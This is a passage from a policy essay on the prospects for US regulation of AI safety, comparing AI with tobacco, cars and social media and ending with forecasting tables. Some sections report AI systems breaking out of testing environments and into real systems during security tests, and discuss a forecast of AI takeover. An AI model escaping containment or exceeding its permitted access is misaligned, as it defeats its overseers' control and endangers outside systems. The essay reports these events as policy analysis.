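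The table counts subjects and doesn't measure how strict the laws are, and a narrow law on deepfakes is much easier to pass than regulation of a whole industry. Still, the table suggests that legislators act most readily when they can picture a victim. Even among deepfake bills, those on intimate images have done better than those on political material. As of March 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's federal bill tracker, the Senate had passed a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a bill against deceptive AI-made election material had only been introduced.

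AI safety has also lost legislative time to more visible harms. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a committee session on the planned AI bill, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

However, how much the public worries doesn't explain the pattern very well. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet the employment laws mostly deal with discrimination and notice, and would not stop a company from replacing its staff. Legislators have no answer to job losses as simple as ordering a website to delete an image, so widespread anxiety about work has produced little law.

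Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader after the midterms (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He said that young people worry about careers, families about energy bills and farmers about water, while the warnings of a catastrophe come from AI experts. He still asked the candidates for a plan that would include outside evaluation of AI companies, and wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. Public anger about bills and jobs may therefore help safety policy indirectly, if politicians who want to act on AI turn to the experts for ideas.

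### Break-ins, resignations and cyberattacks

Several events in 2026 could have been focusing events for AI safety. Politicians often cited them, but mostly to support bills they had already written.

In late July an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026). The breakout gave her a good argument for the bill but can't have caused it, because she and the other sponsors had released their draft seven weeks earlier.

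More cases followed, and by 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they explicitly linked the request to the incidents, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public websites had removed any doubt about the danger. But the senators had introduced the bill a year earlier, and by early December it had not become law.

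The strongest reaction came in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts began within about a week and that interest in older ones revived. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he has with a Republican colleague that would require a "kill switch" so that a person could shut an AI system down. He also privately proposed creating a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

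Some of this activity had little to do with the warnings. One new effort was a caucus on small AI businesses, which also wanted to work on federal rules. The September warnings can't have started the Senate negotiations either, because Cruz had planned and cancelled a committee session before August. The warnings probably made members of Congress more eager to be seen acting, but they didn't sway the people who controlled the calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past election day, and argued that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

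The president's task force came next, about three weeks after the "hoax" remark. It may have been a response to the warnings or the break-ins, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are the event most likely to affect ordinary users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. In the United States, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland cited recent cyber disruptions and AI hacking in the plan he sent Hickenlooper on 23 November, as part of his challenge to Chuck Schumer for majority leader. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for the risks they create. He was replying within four days to a letter from Hickenlooper, so the immediate prompt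 was a colleague whose vote he wanted.

Cyberattacks are also a weak argument for the bills now in Congress. The British centre found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. A law on the biggest developers might limit resold access, but it would do much less to stop an attacker running a small free model. Congress might protect hospitals or water companies better by paying for them to update their software.

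Van Hollen's plan would also need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need.

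## What do the earlier cases predict for AI safety policy?

The earlier cases suggest that governments will keep regulating AI's visible harms but do much less about severe risks unless a disaster happens first. Many commentators instead expect either that Americans will get used to AI or that public anger will soon bring its makers under control.

### Will people get used to AI?

The headline of The Washington Post's *AI is just another technology Americans don’t like but can’t stop using* (2026), an article featuring Virginia Tech technology and society scholar Lee Vinsel, suggests the calmest forecast. If the headline is right, people will probably complain about AI, keep using it and gradually stop asking for new laws. A Scientific American column applies similar reasoning to fear of new technology. The columnist's grandparents were warned about radio, the columnist about television,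 and today's children about smartphones, but the predicted disasters never happen.

History supports the part of this forecast about use, since Americans kept using Facebook after every scandal, but using it didn't lead them to trust it. Noahpinion's *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?* points out that Americans usually embraced earlier technologies wholeheartedly, so they have little experience of warming to one they dislike this much. The political scientist Adam Berinsky also told The Washington Post that if he didn't trust AI, he wouldn't trust its outputs in the first place, according to an MIT notice (Daniel, 2026). More answers from a chatbot won't reassure people who already distrust AI in this way.

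AI will also keep changing while people get used to it. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* contrasts it with the printing press and the mechanical clock, whose basic abilities changed little after their invention. An accountant who has come to accept a chatbot that drafts emails may feel differently about one that does the accounts.

The "doomsday never arrives" argument is flawed when the fear is human extinction. People can only look back on extinction warnings that turned out to be wrong, so every past warning would be a false alarm whether or not the next one was true.

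Even if people do come round, Congress may still regulate. Americans liked their cars in 1966, when Congress created federal safety standards for them.

### Will anger bring regulation?

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), by Darrell West, describes a cycle of reform. Advocates promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and policymakers respond with new rules. Politicians who dismiss the problems risk losing credibility. West's examples are cars, television and the internet.

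The cycle fits cars well but not the internet, at least in the United States, where Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law after three decades. If the cycle can take anywhere from one year to more than 30, it doesn't help much in predicting when Congress will regulate AI.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because job losses, hacking and surveillance will have affected voters personally. McGuire cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models were doubling about every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double eight times between early 2026 and the election, making the best models about 250 times as capable. McGuire also fears that if Congress waits for pressure to build, it will respond to a crisis with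 hasty rules that fail to protect people and still damage American industry.

In the midterms, only 1% to 3% of voters put AI or data centres first. For this forecast to hold, AI would have to overtake the cost of living as voters' top concern within two years. Such a jump is possible. In 2001, terrorism went from barely registering in American polls to the top of the list within weeks, but it took an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people.

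Some journalists think the jump has begun. In *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Curi (2026) described the midterm results as a rebuke to technology companies. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) argued that Democrats had won a mandate to rein in the leading AI labs as well as data centres, and asked whether they could avoid repeating their mistakes from the social media era. The parties' failure to agree on a general social media law is not encouraging.

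### Will the anger stop at data centres?

People may instead fight data centres and other visible harms while the most capable models go largely unregulated. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, suspect that AI companies are counting on this, because they can win the sites that matter to them and accept losing many others. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a facility backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let construction go ahead.

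Opposition to data centers blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). But Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, warns that local bans could move computing to states or countries with weaker oversight without slowing AI much.

David Krueger, an AI researcher and the founder of Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself and don't care only about the buildings. He adds that stopping AI would require targeting the chips. A consulting firm that advises AI labs found that only a small fraction of people who oppose data centres live near one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). This supports Krueger's view, because people who live far away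 don't hear the noise and many of them are probably objecting to something else. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* suggests that they focus on buildings because they can speak at a council meeting but can't stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model.

Krueger may be right about what many voters feel. But when a pollster asked voters what worried them about data centres, they named electricity bills more often than harms from AI, and cheaper electricity would satisfy some of them. The AI safety laws passed so far also fit the forecast that anger will stay focused on visible harms, since no mass campaign pushed for any of them.

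### Should safety advocates welcome hostility to AI?

People who campaign on severe AI risks disagree about whether to join forces with others who dislike AI. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that hostility could be powerful enough to slow unsafe development. An employee who is thinking of leaking a safety report is more likely to do so if the public will be grateful. Campaigners and investors can hold companies to the safety promises they make to please the public. Each hostile town council or state attorney general adds a little delay and makes companies worry about the next one.

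The essay mainly argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, which favours caution. Since few voters treat AI as a priority, it recommends talking more about job losses and surveillance, even though its main concern is extinction. It also admits that anger could backfire, and that nobody knows which messages would do more harm than good. One reader replied that many people who dislike AI think superintelligence is a myth companies invented to sell their products. Such people are awkward allies for anyone trying to regulate superintelligence.

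Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the best case against a popular movement. It argues that movements need simple, lasting demands, but the right safety policy keeps changing with the technology. For example, a demand for a rule based on a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations would already be out of date. The EU's AI Act still uses that threshold, so legislators also have trouble keeping up with the technology.

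An AI safety movement also couldn't tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can measure a decline in the probability of catastrophe. Leicht therefore expects members to drift towards causes where they can see results, such as jobs or the environment. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits if the number stops falling.

Leicht also worries that paid organising would discredit support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate refused to block state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition to blocking them was genuine. If safety groups had organised it, the industry could have called it fake. Critics already make that kind of accusation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, for example, says that organisations survey people to find whatever messages will turn them against AI. Leicht would rather fund narrow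 groups, such as young people campaigning against AI-made child abuse images.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replies that the safety movement is too small to succeed alone. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them men. A 2025 poll found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised by then will shape the result. The article also argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. A month after the protest, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house.

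*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition based on concern about concentrated power, which people with very different views of AI share. Schneier and Sanders would be natural members, but they regard the fight between AI companies over safety as "more marketing than principled concern" and want campaigners to talk about corporate wealth and political influence instead. A coalition that included them could win a tax on computing without ever asking for AI models to be tested.

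Joining other causes could also turn AI into a partisan issue. *The current AI strategic landscape* warns of "a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a left-versus-right issue. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* suggests that advocates fight openly for licensing, treaties and controls on computing power, but keep quiet about immigration or the Middle East. This seems sensible in the United States, where an AI safety law will almost certainly need votes from both parties.

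The earlier cases support Leicht's argument for keeping demands narrow. The non-smokers who changed American law in the 1970s began by asking for separate sections. But public hostility is most useful against products that need permission, as genetically modified crops did in Europe. Data centres need permission too, but an American developer can release a model without government approval. Until that changes, public opinion may be effective against data centres but not against model releases, which safety advocates most want to slow down.

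### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

So far, severe AI risks have few identifiable victims who could sue or testify, which makes strong regulation less likely. This may be changing. In mid-November 2026, a Fortune headline described Americans' bank accounts and airline tickets as under attack from "rogue AI". Stranded passengers are victims in a limited sense, but they would struggle to prove which model caused the disruption, and most would be satisfied with a refund and better software.

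A severe AI accident would harm people who had never used AI, which makes regulation more likely because it removes the argument that users accepted the risk. Second-hand smoke did the same for cigarettes. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). But people can't sense the danger from an AI model the way non-smokers could smell smoke every day, and a disaster that proved the danger might be too large for anyone to pass a law afterwards.

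Unlike cigarettes or Instagram, AI is also something governments want for their own security. McGuire quotes an American admiral who said that AI had cut some work in the war in Iran from hours or days to seconds, and argues that America's other security priorities depend on keeping its lead in AI. This interest in security makes limits on development less likely, since any delay appears to help China, but it makes other safety rules more likely, including protection against theft and government testing of new models. Worries about national security also led Congress to pass the TikTok law.

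AI changes faster than legislators can work. New York's safety law takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. If capabilities double every four months, the best models will become more than 20 times as capable in that time. Cigarettes did much the same thing in 2009 as in 1964, so old evidence and rules still applied. Rapid change makes laws more likely to be out of date, though it also makes another shocking incident more likely. An agency that could update its rules would help, but legislators would have to trust it with broad powers.

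### Tobacco's timetable and Christiano's

Christiano told the Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and nobody could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A week later, he estimated the danger at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

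These figures can be used to estimate the chance of a takeover before a law arrives. If the risk is *r* each year and the law takes *t* years, that chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table is only an illustration because it assumes a constant risk, which Christiano did not suggest.

| If strong rules took as long as | Years | Chance of a takeover first, at 1% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
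| Car safety standards, from Nader's book until they applied | 2 | 2% | 19% |
| Limits on teenagers' use of Instagram, from the Facebook leak | 5 | 5% | 41% |
| The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, from the 1964 report | 7 | 7% | 52% |
| Federal authority over cigarettes, from the 1964 report | 45 | 36% | 99% |

If the annual risk, *r*, is 10%, even regulating AI as quickly as cars were regulated would leave nearly a one in five chance of acting too late. If *r* is 1%, a delay as long as tobacco's would still be reckless. Someone who thinks *r* is one in a million can reasonably wait for more evidence, so much of the disagreement about urgency is about the size of *r*.

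Older forecasts of public backlash assumed much more time. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an entry in an essay competition, allowed about 20 years for a movement to arise and slow the technology by 2043. Christiano's forecast leaves no time for a movement like the non-smokers'.

Companies may have time to act. Christiano thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which would take at least months, possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

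### How much can eight cases prove?

Five of the eight earlier cases ended in strong regulation: tobacco, cars, nuclear power, social media for teenagers, and genetically modified food in Europe. This does not mean that AI has a five in eight chance of being strongly regulated.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a probability from a few cases. Suppose that nothing is known beforehand, so every possible rate *p* of strong regulation is equally likely. If *k* of *n* cases ended in strong regulation, each rate gets a weight proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because rates that make the observed results more likely deserve more belief. The weighted average of all the rates is then

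(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no real cases, the estimate is ½. With five strong outcomes in eight cases, it is 6/10, or 60%. Including the same two imaginary cases, the 95% range is about 30% to 86%, so strong regulation could be either uncommon or common.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the cases as independent even though teenagers and adults use the same social media apps and modified food appears twice. Cars, phones, nuclear power and modified food in Europe also don't involve widespread use without trust. Excluding them leaves tobacco, modified food in America and the two social media cases. Two of these four ended in strong regulation, which gives an estimate of 50% and a range of about 15% to 85%.

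Choosing famous cases biases the estimate, and the range doesn't reflect that bias. If governments strongly regulated 10 of 40 distrusted products, the true rate would be 25%. But historians might cover half of the regulated products, because those have hearings, villains and a clear ending, and only a tenth of the others. A reader would then find five strongly regulated products and three others, and would estimate a rate of about 60%.

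The choice of cases can also bias predictions toward regulatory failure. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) compares AI companies to tobacco companies and recommends *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency collection of case studies on the consequences of neglecting precaution. The collection may be very informative about how warnings fail, but it can't show how often they fail, because nobody compiles such a collection about products that regulators dealt with in time.

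The estimate is also for strong regulation of some kind, at any date. The chance of strong rules on severe AI risks within three years must be lower, but the formula can't show by how much.

### Predictions that events could prove wrong

The earlier cases can't give a reliable probability, so they are more useful for predicting what will happen under particular conditions. The probabilities below are rough judgements. A "deadly AI incident" is one that kills at least 50 people in the United States and that the federal government publicly blames on an AI model.

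| If | Then | Check on | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadly AI incident happens by the end of 2027 | No federal law will let an official keep an unsafe frontier model off the market | 31 December 2027 | 75% |
| A deadly AI incident happens by the end of 2027 | The House or the Senate will pass a binding AI safety bill within six months of it | 30 June 2028 | 70% |
| Congress enacts a binding AI safety law by the end of 2028 | The law will override some state rules on severe risk | 31 December 2028 | 85% |
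| Congress doesn't override state laws on AI or data centres in 2027 | More states will enact new limits or charges on data centres than new AI safety laws | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
| AI use rises again in 2027 | More than 31% of Americans will still tell Gallup that AI does more harm than good | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| Unemployment stays below 7% until the 2028 election | Exit polls won't find AI to be voters' most important issue | 30 November 2028 | 90% |

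The prediction about a deadly incident is based on car safety and European privacy law, where legislators were already working on legislation when the scandal broke. Congress has AI safety bills ready now. The prediction about overriding state rules is based on cigarette labels, genetically modified food and the federal AI bills, since companies have usually wanted something in return for accepting national rules.

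The first row is the best test of the comparison with earlier products. If Congress gives an official the power to block unsafe models before anyone has died, warnings from experts and AI companies will have prompted regulation, as victims did for tobacco and cars. Tobacco's history would then be a poor guide to AI, and safety advocates would have less reason to seek allies among people angry about their electricity bills.
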